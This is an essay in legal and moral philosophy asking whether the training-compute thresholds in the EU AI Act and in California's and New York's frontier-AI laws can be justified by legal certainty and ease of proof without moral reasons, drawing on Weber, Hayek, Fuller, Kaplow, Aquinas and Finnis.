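# Can technical thresholds in AI law be justified without moral reasons?

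## The rules at issue and what it would mean for them to be morally neutral

A formal rule is a legal rule whose application depends on a fact that people can check without evaluating the case, such as a number, a date or a signature. Artificial intelligence (AI) laws rely heavily on such rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, all identify the most powerful AI models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Supporters say formal rules provide legal certainty, meaning that people can know in advance what the law requires of them, and make proof easier, since it is usually quicker to establish a number than to judge danger. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether these two advantages can justify a rule without moral reasons when the number also determines who carries a burden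 and who goes without protection.

The value a legislator picks for a formal rule can matter a lot or very little, as a few familiar rules outside AI show. Traffic law requires everyone in a country to drive on the same side of the road. Britain uses the left and France the right, and drivers in neither country have a complaint about it. All that matters is that everyone in one place uses the same side. Changing sides costs money and causes some confusion, as Swedes found in 1967 when they moved from left to right, but nobody thinks they had been wrong to drive on the left.

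The witness requirement for wills is similar but not quite the same. English law requires two witnesses to the signature. It could require one or three, and it required at least three for wills of land until the Wills Act of 1837. A higher number makes forgery and coercion harder, but it also defeats more genuine wills, because a will signed in front of one witness too few is invalid, however plain the intention. Two is a compromise between upholding forged or coerced wills and rejecting genuine ones, and a legislature could get the compromise somewhat wrong. Still, the people who gain from it and the people who lose by it come from the same population, and hardly anyone knows beforehand which group they will be in.

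A filing deadline can help one group at the expense of another. If tenants have 30 days to appeal against an eviction, a shorter period would help landlords and a longer one would help tenants. Changing the period to 31 days would hardly matter, but cutting it to 3 would matter a great deal, above all to tenants without a lawyer. A voting age goes further, because it determines who can take part in government at all. When Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, and Austria lowered its own to 16 in 2007, the people who gained the vote had had no vote on the change.

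The deadline example also shows that "it doesn't matter which number we pick" is a claim about a range of numbers. Within the same rule, it can be true of the choice between 30 and 31 but false of the choice between 30 and 3.

The alternative to a formal rule is an open standard, a legal test that needs judgement in each case, such as "reasonable care". A legislature could replace the 30 days with "a reasonable time", or the voting age with "mature enough to vote". Officials would then have to assess each citizen's maturity before an election, which is much of the reason for using a fixed age instead. But a formal rule misclassifies some cases near its boundary. It is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. A voting age of 18 is both, because it lets some immature adults vote and excludes some mature children.

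### Compute thresholds

Training an AI model means adjusting its numerical parameters, many billions of them in a large model, through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers stored as digits and a scale, much as in scientific notation. Article 3(67) of the AI Act, as consolidated by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" on such numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, not a speed. A processor performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, and ten thousand of them running together would take eleven and a half days.

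A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a legal presumption apply. The lowest one now in use, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in July 2025. The AI Act itself gives no number in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold is still excluded if it does only one specialised job, such as transcription or weather forecasting. The overview describes the guidelines as a draft that still awaited translation and formal adoption,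 so 10^23, as the Commission's reading of a definition that the legislators left open, has a weaker legal footing than the other numbers.

The Act itself sets the second European threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The American thresholds are ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations on a broad data set, with general, adaptable output. New York's definition, in the State Senate's text of the amending bill S. 8828, uses the same number. Both states also count the compute used for later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and other material modifications. The same figure had already appeared in Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI, which Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) lists as revoked.

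The duties and dates in the table come from those texts and four others. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the starting date of SB 53, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the text of the law's main duty for large developers, and the National Law Review gives the law's reporting periods. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* gives the dates for New York.

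| Training compute | Legal source | What follows from crossing the line | Status in October 2026 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, with output in language, images or video | EU: Commission guidelines on Article 3(63) of the AI Act | The provider must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are free of the first two duties. | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | artificialintelligenceact.eu; Osborne Clarke |
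| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU: AI Act, Article 51(2) | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", and with it the status of a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. | In force on the same dates; full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Osborne Clarke; artificialintelligenceact.eu |
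| More than 10^26 FLOP | US: Executive Order 14110 | Reporting requirements for the developer | Revoked | Ansari |
| More than 10^26 operations, later modifications included | California: SB 53 | The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. | In force since 1 January 2026 | Orrick; DLA Piper; Public.Law; National Law Review |
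| More than 10^26 operations, later modifications included | New York: RAISE Act as amended | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours where life is in danger. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; Davis Polk |

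The revision of the AI Act in the summer of 2026 did not change the rules in the EU rows. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added prohibitions and changed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but the list of amendments in its official text goes from Article 50(7) straight to Article 56(6). Articles 51 to 55, which contain the 10^25 presumption, the notification procedure and the duties that follow, therefore remain as adopted in 2024. The amended Article 97 still lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure.

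An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, also from the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model by combining the threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The amended definition has no cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the earlier law also identified "large" developers by compute, while the amendment identifies them by revenue. The legislators made these changes within a few months and kept the 10^26 threshold.

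A developer that crosses one of these thresholds becomes subject mostly to open-ended standards. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and somebody has to judge what is adequate. New York's statute forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. With a numerical threshold, a firm can be fairly certain whether it has duties, but much less certain what they require.

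### Aim, proxy and cut-off

Every threshold rule has an aim (what the legislators want to catch), a proxy (what they measure instead) and a cut-off (the value at which the rule applies). For the 10^25 line, the aim is to catch systemic risk, the proxy is cumulative training compute and the cut-off is 10^25 FLOP. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This aim serves the purposes in Article 1, which include a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, alongside a working internal market and support for innovation.

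Two inferences connect the proxy to the aim. The first is from compute to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the second is from those capabilities to risk. Either can fail in a particular case. A developer can use a great deal of compute on a mediocre model, and a capable model may have features that keep it from being dangerous. The legislators evidently expected failures in both directions. Article 52(2) addresses over-inclusion by allowing a provider above the line to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This makes the presumption rebuttable, meaning that the legal conclusion follows from the proven fact unless the party concerned shows otherwise. Article 51(1)(b) addresses under-inclusion by allowing the Commission to classify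 a model as one with systemic risk even if nobody has shown that it crossed the line.

Of the three parts, Ansari objects to the proxy. Developers can raise a model's performance after training, for instance by letting it attempt a problem many times or reason for longer before it answers. In his example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The figures are illustrative, not measured. But if he is even roughly right, the second model falls below the European threshold and both American ones. Changing the cut-off would not fully solve the problem, because lowering it to 10^24 would catch that model along with many weaker ones.

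A different objection concerns only the cut-off. The European rule's aim is defined relative to the most advanced models of the day, but 10^25 is a fixed number. As developers train with more compute, a model just above the line falls further behind the most advanced ones but is still presumed to match them. Article 51(3) addresses this by directing the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

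In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise legislators to begin with the outcome they want, design the threshold around it, and be ready to replace the metric as well as update the value. This is good advice, and it implies that a reason for the aim is not enough to justify the number. California's legislature may have had excellent grounds for worrying about what a State Assembly committee analysis calls "the most powerful and expensive models", but those grounds do not determine whether the threshold should be 10^26 or half that.

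### Four senses of "morally neutral"

People who describe a compute threshold as a technical matter, free of moral content, can mean any of four things:

1. The rule is neutral in wording: it uses no moral words.
2. It is neutral in choice: the available values are equally good, morally speaking, so it doesn't matter which of them the legislators pick.
3. It is neutral in its reason: the ground for having the rule is not a moral one.
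4. It is neutral in effect: its consequences favour nobody.

Neutrality of wording is the easiest kind to check and the least informative. "Greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" is neutrally worded, but so is "more than fifty people", which in New York's definition of a catastrophic risk refers to the dead and seriously injured. The classic warning is the literacy test for voters that Oklahoma introduced in 1910, which exempted anyone who had held the right to vote on 1 January 1866 or earlier, along with his descendants. The exemption depended on checkable facts about dates and ancestry and did not mention race. Very few black Americans had held the right to vote in January 1866, so the test fell mainly on black voters, as its drafters intended. The Supreme Court struck the exemption down in 1915.

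Neutrality of choice is a stronger claim and, like the claim about 30 and 31 days, it needs a range. Perhaps nothing of moral weight separates 1.0 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^25. The gap between the European and the American lines is harder to dismiss. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in both places has to assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, yet the model is not a frontier model in California. If the choice were indifferent over the whole range from 10^25 to 10^26, neither legislature could have made a mistake by choosing as it did. Someone who thinks that one of them asks too much, or the other too little, has already given up neutrality of choice over that range. (The comparison is not perfect, since the duties behind the two lines differ.)

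The third sense concerns the reason for the rule, which could mean the reason for regulating or the reason for regulating by number. The reason for regulating is openly moral in every law in the table that is still on the books. New York's legislators, for example, found that advanced AI systems developed without careful diligence could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and wanting to prevent mass death is a moral reason. One could still argue that once a legislature has its aim, predictability and ease of proof are enough to justify setting a threshold and choosing a particular number for it. Legislators do give reasons of this kind. In recital 46 of the 2026 Regulation, the EU's legislators cite legal certainty as the ground for bringing the amendments into force urgently. Whether legal certainty is itself a moral good is a separate dispute.

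Strict neutrality of effect is very rare, and compute thresholds do not have it. A firm above the threshold pays for evaluations, reports and security that a firm just below it can skip. People who might be harmed by a model below the threshold lack the protection those duties provide. New York's $500 million revenue threshold explicitly spares smaller companies, and the same law exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. There may be good reasons for each of these differences, but those reasons would justify the rules without making them neutral.

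A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. Driving on the left is neutral in wording and choice, and nearly so in effect, but we have a rule of the road because people die without one. A court may set a filing deadline purely to keep its calendar in order, a reason with almost no moral content, yet the deadline will still fall hardest on people without lawyers. A voting age is neutral only in its wording.

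The hardest question is whether the choice of a number can be morally neutral when it leaves some people better off and others worse off. School entry dates suggest that it can. In England a child born on 31 August starts school almost a year younger than a classmate born on the previous 1 September, which is a real disadvantage. If the cut-off moved to 31 December, children born in late December would have that disadvantage instead, and it is hard to see why either group has the better claim to be spared. The choice of date is therefore arguably neutral, even though its effects are not. Moving the European line from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 would also change who loses, but here the two groups stand to lose very different things. Some developers would no longer have their duties, and people exposed to those developers' models would lose the protection that goes with them.

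## The case that predictability and proof are enough

Someone who defends compute thresholds on purely formal grounds can admit that moving the European line would change who loses and how much. They would argue that legislators have to draw the line somewhere, that everybody needs to know where it is and be able to prove which side of it a model falls on, and that the number needs no further justification. Writers on AI policy who support compute thresholds instead defend compute as a rough measure of danger, so the purely formal case has to come from legal theory, where its parts have a long history.

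### Applying a rule without judging the case

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) wanted to explain why people in modern states obey officials they have never met. Duncan Kennedy's 2004 essay *The Disenchantment of Logically Formal Legal Rationality* sets out Weber's answer. In Weber's account, modern law separates making rules from applying them. A legislature may enact a rule out of expediency, conviction or both, but officials must apply it impersonally. They have authority only as far as the rules give it to them, and people obey the rules rather than the person. Weber called legal thinking formally rational when officials decide by legal rules alone, and substantively rational when they bring in outside norms, such as ethical imperatives, considerations of utility or political maxims.

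The most developed form of formal legal rationality, which Weber found in the German legal scholarship of his day, rests on five postulates. First, every decision applies an abstract legal proposition to a concrete set of facts. Second, legal logic can always derive the decision from such propositions. Third, the law has no gaps, or lawyers must treat it as if it had none. Fourth, whatever lawyers cannot construe in legal terms is legally irrelevant. Fifth, every social act either carries out the law or infringes it.

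In *Economy and Society*, Weber described a simple kind of legal formalism in which the result depends on an external fact, such as the speaking of certain words or the signing of a document. He thought this kind the most rigorous. The number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model is such a fact. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if that number is greater than 10^25, whatever the official applying the rule thinks of the company or of AI.

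Weber's account doesn't justify anything by itself. By legitimacy he meant the likelihood that people will obey beyond what the threat of punishment would explain. This is a fact about the people, whatever the merits of the rule. Impersonality is a demand on the officials who apply the law, so it explains why they can leave morality out when they apply the 10^25 line, but it gives legislators no reason to choose that line over another. To draw a justification from Weber, defenders of the formal view have to add that impersonal application is worth having. Habermas objected that Weber's formal qualities of law were never free of moral content.

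Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, argues that insisting on rigid rules goes together with an individualist view of society, which he contrasts with an altruist one. Though he has no great love of such rules, he accepts that formal rules give certainty and restrain arbitrary officials, and he treats this as common ground since at least the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Jhering. Arbitrariness here means the hidden use of criteria that don't fit the rule's purpose, from corruption to political bias. This is a danger in AI regulation, where a few very rich companies have a lot at stake in what an official decides. A numerical threshold makes officials harder to lobby because they only have to compare two numbers.

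Kennedy acknowledges that any age limit, such as the voting age, misclassifies some people. He says this amounts to "requiring official arbitrariness", because an age of majority of 21 makes officials treat a mature 20-year-old as immature. A legislature that adopts the limit anyway has concluded that letting officials judge each person's maturity would be worse.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule guides people only if it holds even in cases where following it doesn't serve its purpose. A restaurant might ban dogs because they annoy customers, though a quiet, well-trained dog annoys nobody. If the manager admits every such dog, the ban adds nothing to the instruction "keep out whatever annoys the customers", and every owner has to argue at the door about their dog's temperament. The European threshold raises the same problem when a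 model above 10^25 FLOP is plainly harmless. Its provider may argue that it presents no systemic risk, but Article 52(2) reserves this argument for exceptional cases. If the Commission accepted it for every harmless model, the threshold would still determine who has to argue first, but no provider would know its duties until the argument was over.

Schauer treats the usual complaint about formal rules as a description of how they work. According to *The Formality of Contractual Obligation*, Patrick Atiyah and Robert Summers consider a rule's content more formal the more it rests on fiat and the more over-inclusive or under-inclusive it is in relation to its aims. The 10^25 threshold is highly formal on both counts, and a defender of the formal view can comfortably accept that.

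### Fixing the rule in advance

Rules matter to the people who plan around them as well as to officials. In a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* on planning and the Rule of Law, Hayek (1944) suggests that having "a rule applied always without exceptions" matters more than what the rule is. He adds that the content is often of minor importance, and gives the example of which side of the road we drive on. The rule lets us predict what other drivers will do, but only if it applies in every case, including those in which it strikes us as unjust.

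His economic argument for fixed rules is that only individuals know their own circumstances well enough to make good plans, and they can use that knowledge only if they can predict what the state will do. The state is predictable only if it acts on rules that it laid down without regard to the circumstances of the moment. The argument fits AI developers well. They have to commit to chips, electricity and staff long before a model exists. At that stage they can budget for the duties that apply at 10^25 FLOP, which they could hardly do if the duties depended on whether the finished model turned out to be "too dangerous". Kennedy quotes a much older version of the argument, Montesquieu's remark that farming suffered in the Ottoman Empire because no title to land was safe from the whims of its rulers.

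Hayek also distrusted words such as "fair" and "reasonable" in legislation, because they leave individual cases to the discretion of a judge or authority. By his standard, the thresholds are the best part of the AI Act, and the duty to provide "an adequate level" of cybersecurity is a mistake.

Certainty depends on the whole set of rules as well as on each one. Kennedy points out that separate ages for voting, drinking, driving, making contracts and marrying create doubtful cases that one general age of majority would remove, even though each age is clear. A developer that sells in Europe, California and New York now faces three different thresholds, each with its own duties. On purely formal grounds, a single worldwide threshold would be better than three, and its exact value would hardly matter.

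But Hayek said only that the content of a rule is "often" unimportant, and he gave the conditions. Formal rules should be meant to last so long that nobody can know which particular people they will help. On his account, legislators are impartial when they have no answer to the kind of question we would settle by tossing a coin, and they cannot avoid taking sides once they can foresee the effects on particular people. Compute thresholds do badly on this test. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* reassured readers that with a slowly rising threshold only a handful of the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would have to comply. A legislator who can name the companies knows whom the rule will affect. The thresholds also don't look permanent, since the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its own as technology changes.

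A follower of Hayek can reply that he accepted factory laws and building regulations, even though their immediate effects on particular people may be well known. He thought they were compatible with the Rule of Law if legislators intended them to be permanent and didn't use them to favour or harm anyone in particular. A duty to evaluate powerful models resembles a factory law more than an order to one company. But Hayek admitted that the distinction blurs as the immediate effects grow in importance, and most of the argument about compute thresholds concerns their immediate effects. His view therefore strongly supports keeping the number fixed, but gives only weak support to the claim that it doesn't matter which number it is.

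Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who served as justice minister in the early 1920s, held in his *Legal Philosophy* of 1932 that law should serve justice, practical purposes and legal certainty. People disagree about justice and about purposes, and no one can prove the others wrong, so some authority has to decide what counts as law. In his view, settling the dispute matters more than settling it in the just or the useful way. This argument applies even when a rule's effects are known. It seems to fit AI well, because experts disagree about how dangerous a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is likely to be, and if legislators wait for them to agree, developers have no rule in the meantime.

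After the Nazi period, Radbruch limited the claim. In a 1946 essay he still gave enacted law priority even when it was unjust or served the people badly, except where its conflict with justice had become intolerable. A defender of compute thresholds can accept this exception, because a threshold set ten times too high or too low is far from the kind of law Radbruch had in mind. But his 1946 formula addresses judges applying an existing statute. A legislator still deciding what to enact has to consider justice and the good of the people as well as certainty.

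### Evidence, caution and channelling

Contract lawyers have worked out in more detail what people gain from legal form. Under the common law, a promise normally binds only if the other party gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, asked why in "Consideration and Form" (1941). In the passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, he separates two kinds of objection to enforcing a promise made without consideration. Some concern how the promise was made, because there may be no reliable evidence of it or the person may have acted on impulse. A formality such as a seal removes both worries. Others concern the substance of the promise, such as the objection that promises of gifts are not important enough to be worth a court's time, and a seal does not remove these.

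Fuller drew three functions of legal form from this. It provides evidence that a transaction took place, it cautions people before they bind themselves, and it gives them recognised channels for what they want to do. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of an open textbook on contracts, counts deterrence as a fourth, though Fuller treated it together with caution. He compared channelling to language. A speaker has to fit half-formed thoughts into conventional words, and a person with a plan for some property has to find the lease, sealed contract or conveyance closest to it. He also borrowed Jhering's comparison of legal form to the stamp on a coin, which saves people from having to weigh the metal.

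All three functions apply to compute thresholds, up to a point. Records of chips and running time are evidence that can settle a dispute about whether a model crossed the line. A provider that must notify the Commission within two weeks has a reason to stop and think about what it is building. And a developer can choose its legal status, for example by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 to stay outside California's law on frontier models.

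The channelling function shows where the comparison fails. Kennedy explains that formalities rest on the lawmaker's indifference between the things people may choose to do. Under property law, an owner may sell a house or let it, as long as the owner makes the choice clear. If the owner skips the formality, the usual sanction is that courts ignore the transaction. Kennedy contrasts formalities with laws at the other extreme, such as the prohibition of murder, which are meant to stop people from doing something.

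Compute thresholds don't forbid large models, and legislators may well be indifferent to whether a company trains one, but they do care whether a dangerous model escapes evaluation. If a developer stops at 9 × 10^25 operations to avoid the duties, and the model is about as capable as one just above the line, the threshold has channelled the developer's conduct perfectly but the law has failed. This doesn't happen with wills or leases, because their formalities serve the people who use them. In *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, a study of Fuller's article, Kennedy (2000) criticizes Fuller for leaving no place for what writers of the time called the "social" side of contract law. In AI regulation, the people outside the transaction are the ones the law is meant to protect.

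### When a rule is worth writing

In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow treated predictability as something that costs money. He distinguished formal rules from open standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, while lawyers, officials and judges do it for a standard afterwards or case by case. A rule therefore costs more to write and a standard costs more to use, so the better choice depends largely on how often people will need an answer.

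Suppose a formal rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while an open standard costs 10 to write and 6 each time. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 6n. The totals are equal at 18 uses, and after that the rule costs less.

| Uses | Formal rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 70 |
| 18 | 118 | 118 |
| 20 | 120 | 130 |
| 75 | 175 | 460 |

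A numerical threshold has little or no cost advantage if a law targets between 10 and 20 models. With 10 models an open standard is much cheaper, and with 20 the threshold is only slightly cheaper. A legislature that expected a dozen such models could save money by writing "models that pose a systemic risk" and letting a regulator decide about each one. This is a problem for the formal view, which tends to assume that ease of proof always favours a number.

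However, the count should include every developer near the line, because even those who turn out to be below it need an answer. If 15 models are above the threshold and the developers of another 60 have to check, there are 75 uses, and the rule costs less than half as much as the open standard. Most of the saving comes from models the law isn't trying to catch. Developers may also need to check twice, once when they plan a training run and again when it ends, so even 10 models would produce 20 uses. Transformer makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. If regulators dropped compute thresholds and measured dangerous capabilities directly, they would have to demand expensive evaluations of every new model, including thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk.

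Frequent rewriting weakens the case for a fixed number, because an open standard such as "the most advanced models" keeps up with technology without being rewritten. If each new version of the rule costs another 100, it takes 20 more uses to recover that cost, so a rule that goes through five versions breaks even only at 98 uses. With three versions, the rule costs less than the standard at 75 uses (375 against 460) but far more at 15 uses (315 against 100). However, changing 10^25 to another figure should cost far less than writing the original rule, and the Commission can do it without new legislation. If an update costs 20, it takes only four more uses to recover that cost.

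An open standard can also get cheaper with use because, as Kennedy notes, judges often produce a narrower rule when they apply one to a particular case. If the first five decisions cost 6 each and later ones 3, the break-even point rises from 18 uses to 38. But Kennedy adds that such rules may be too closely tied to their facts to help much in the next case. That seems a real risk with AI models, which differ from one another and change every few months.

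The example leaves out the cost of mistakes. Kaplow separated a rule's form from its accuracy, since lawmakers can in principle write a rule as detailed as any judge's reasoning. A single compute threshold has no such detail. Suppose it gets one model in ten wrong where an open standard would have got it right, and each mistake costs 20. That adds 2 to the average cost of each use and moves the break-even point to 30. But to put a figure on the failure to catch a dangerous model, somebody has to judge how bad the resulting harm would be, and neither predictability nor ease of proof can help with that.

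### Compute as a measure

If a legislature wants a numerical threshold, there are good reasons to use compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article from the Institute for Law & AI and RAND by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists six advantages. Three of them meet the formal view's requirements: compute is objective and quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. A developer can predict the total if it knows how many chips it will use, how fast they work and how long they will run.

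Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the same points and add that external parties can do the checking. The obvious alternatives do worse, at least on timing, because a model's number of users and its impact become known only after release, as Transformer points out. Whether developers and regulators can count compute this easily is an empirical question, but the formal view needs only some measure that they can count and check, and compute is a plausible candidate.

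None of these authors thinks that predictability and proof are enough. The first advantage that Pistillo and colleagues list is that compute corresponds to a model's performance, and so to its risk. They want regulators to treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it. They also suggest that courts could use compute as an indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm, which makes sense only if compute is evidence of danger. Their sixth advantage, that a threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, is about who ought to carry the burden. Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide what developers must do about a model's dangers.

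Transformer, responding to Governor Newsom's doubts about SB 1047, a Californian bill he had vetoed, concedes that compute is a crude proxy. It proposes testing every model above the threshold, then restricting only those that the tests show to be dangerous. If training compute stops being the main source of capability, as seemed possible after OpenAI's o1 model, one option it suggests is to cover models "with similar capabilities" to those above the line, which it calls a fudge. This would be a serious loss for the formal view, because deciding whether two models have similar capabilities takes judgement, which brings back the open standard that the number was supposed to replace.

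If a threshold needed only formal virtues and no connection to risk, a law could impose its duties on every model whose name has more than ten letters. Developers would know before training whether the law covered them, anyone could check, and applying the rule would take almost no effort. This rule beats a compute threshold on every formal criterion, yet nobody would vote for it. A threshold of 10^30 FLOP does almost as well on those criteria. A million processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 32 years to reach it, so every developer could be certain of having no duties.

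Defenders of the formal view have a good reply to these examples, though it makes their view more modest. They can say that legislators must first settle what they are trying to prevent and find a measure that tracks it at least roughly, which rules out both the ten-letter name and the 10^30 line. Within the range that remains, one number is as certain and as easy to prove as another, so legislators may pick any of them without giving a further reason. As with the tenants' deadline, this is persuasive only if the range is narrow. If it stretches from the European line to the American ones, legislators are also deciding whether everyone who trains a model between them has duties, and they can't justify that decision by pointing out that both numbers are equally easy to check.

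## The case that morality requires a line but leaves its position open

Philosophers in the natural law tradition can explain why a legislature may be free to choose between some numbers but not others. Natural law consists of the principles of right conduct that people can discover by reasoning about what is good for human beings, whether or not a government has enacted them. On this view, moral reasons can show that a community needs a rule, and they exclude most of the places where legislators could put the line, though several may remain. Once the legislators have chosen one, people have a moral reason to keep to it, even if another would have been just as good.

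### Two ways of getting from a principle to a law

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in his *Summa Theologiae* that every genuine human law derives from natural law in one of two ways (New Advent's English text, *Question 95. Human law*). Some laws are conclusions from a moral principle, as the rule against killing follows from the principle that we should harm nobody. Other laws specify something that a principle leaves general. Wrongdoers deserve punishment, but a community has to decide whether a thief pays a fine or goes to prison. Aquinas called this kind of decision *determinatio*, the lawmaker's choice of one specific rule among several that a general principle allows. He compared lawmakers who make such decisions to a craftsman, who has to give the general form of a house a particular shape.

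A law against murder draws some of its force from natural law, because killing would be wrong without a statute. But a determinatio has "no other force than that of human law", so a developer had no moral duty to notify the European Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP until the EU created a legal duty to do so. The developer may well have had a moral duty to find out whether its model was dangerous.

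Aquinas thought that expert and prudent people can see what is best in these choices, and that others should respect their judgement even without proof. He was replying to a Roman jurist's remark that nobody can give a reason for everything legislators enact. His view is plausible for punishment, because judges have been sentencing thieves for thousands of years. The European legislators had much less experience to draw on in 2024, when developers had trained few models above 10^25 FLOP and experts disagreed about how dangerous those models were.

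The same shortage weakens one of Aquinas's reasons for preferring general laws to case-by-case decisions, that legislators have time to consider many instances. Another of his reasons fits AI better. Legislators decide in the abstract about future events, whereas judges have the parties in front of them and may be swayed by love, hatred or greed.

He also thought that a law must suit its purpose, as a saw's shape must suit cutting. The rule that covers models based on the length of their names would fail this test.

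### How a free choice becomes binding

The legal philosopher John Finnis has done much to develop determinatio for modern law. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, he compares legislators to architects commissioned to build a maternity hospital. The commission settles a few things, such as that the doors must be more than two feet high. Every other detail could have been somewhat different, though each needs some rational connection with the commission. In the encyclopedia's *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, Finnis adds that the choice between doors 7.1 and 7.2 feet high is entirely free.

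It may seem odd that a free choice can create a moral duty. The bare fact that a legislature passed a rule can't tell anyone what they ought to do. Finnis's answer is that this fact can be the second premise of an argument whose first premise is moral. For the European threshold, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. People ought to have protection against large-scale harm from AI models, and for this somebody with authority has to specify and enforce rules.
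2. The EU's legislators have specified that, as a rule, providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. So a provider whose model is above that line ought to assess and reduce them.

The first premise doesn't imply the number in the second. The duty in the conclusion is still moral, because the first premise gives people a reason to accept some authoritative choice, and the authorities chose this number. Finnis calls such duties presumptive and defeasible, meaning they hold unless something stronger, such as a serious injustice in the rule, overrides them.

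Finnis thinks legislators rarely have a completely free choice. In a passage of *Natural Law and Natural Rights* that appears in *Finnis on “Determinatio” and Traditions of Practice*, he finds "relatively few points" at which their choice is arbitrary, meaning that the options are equally good, equally bad or impossible to rank. Legislators also have to consider stability and the waste that change involves. Even the choice of which side of the road to drive on is indifferent only in the abstract. If people already tend to keep left and have built their cars and roads for it, a legislature has a good reason to choose left. New York's legislators had a similar reason to keep 10^26 when they amended the RAISE Act in 2026, since California was already applying that number and developers had prepared for it. That would have been a reason to prefer 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 even if both were equally good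 at picking out dangerous models.

The Oxford jurist Tony Honoré argues in "The Dependence of Morality on Law" (1993) that some moral duties are too indefinite to act on until somebody in authority decides what they require. For example, people owe something towards the cost of courts and hospitals, but nobody could work out by reflection alone that their share is £4,310. Tax law sets the amount, and the taxpayer then has a moral duty to pay it.

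Gardner (2010), in *Law and Morality*, cites Honoré's paper and calls morality "gappy". Morality does not settle whether to drive on the left or the right. Its principles can also conflict, as when killing one innocent person would stop the killing of two, and its concepts can be indeterminate, as when we ask whether someone can be cruel to be kind. In some of these cases the best solution is whichever one people can converge on, and law helps them do so. Brownlee and Child (2017), in *Can the Law Help Us to be Moral?*, describe the law as turning the vague duty to drive safely into a concrete guide.

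AI developers have a duty of care that is just as vague. They should take precautions to keep their models from contributing to mass death, but they can't tell from conscience alone how large a model must be before those precautions have to include a formal risk assessment and a notice to the authorities. On Honoré's argument, a developer that offers a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in both Europe and California has a moral duty to carry out the European risk assessment but no matching duty in California, although the model is equally dangerous in both places. This is odd, but I think the natural lawyer should accept it. The developer owes people reasonable care everywhere, and only the European legislators have spelled out this part of it. The lack of a matching duty in California doesn't mean that the developer may release a model there without checking whether it is dangerous.

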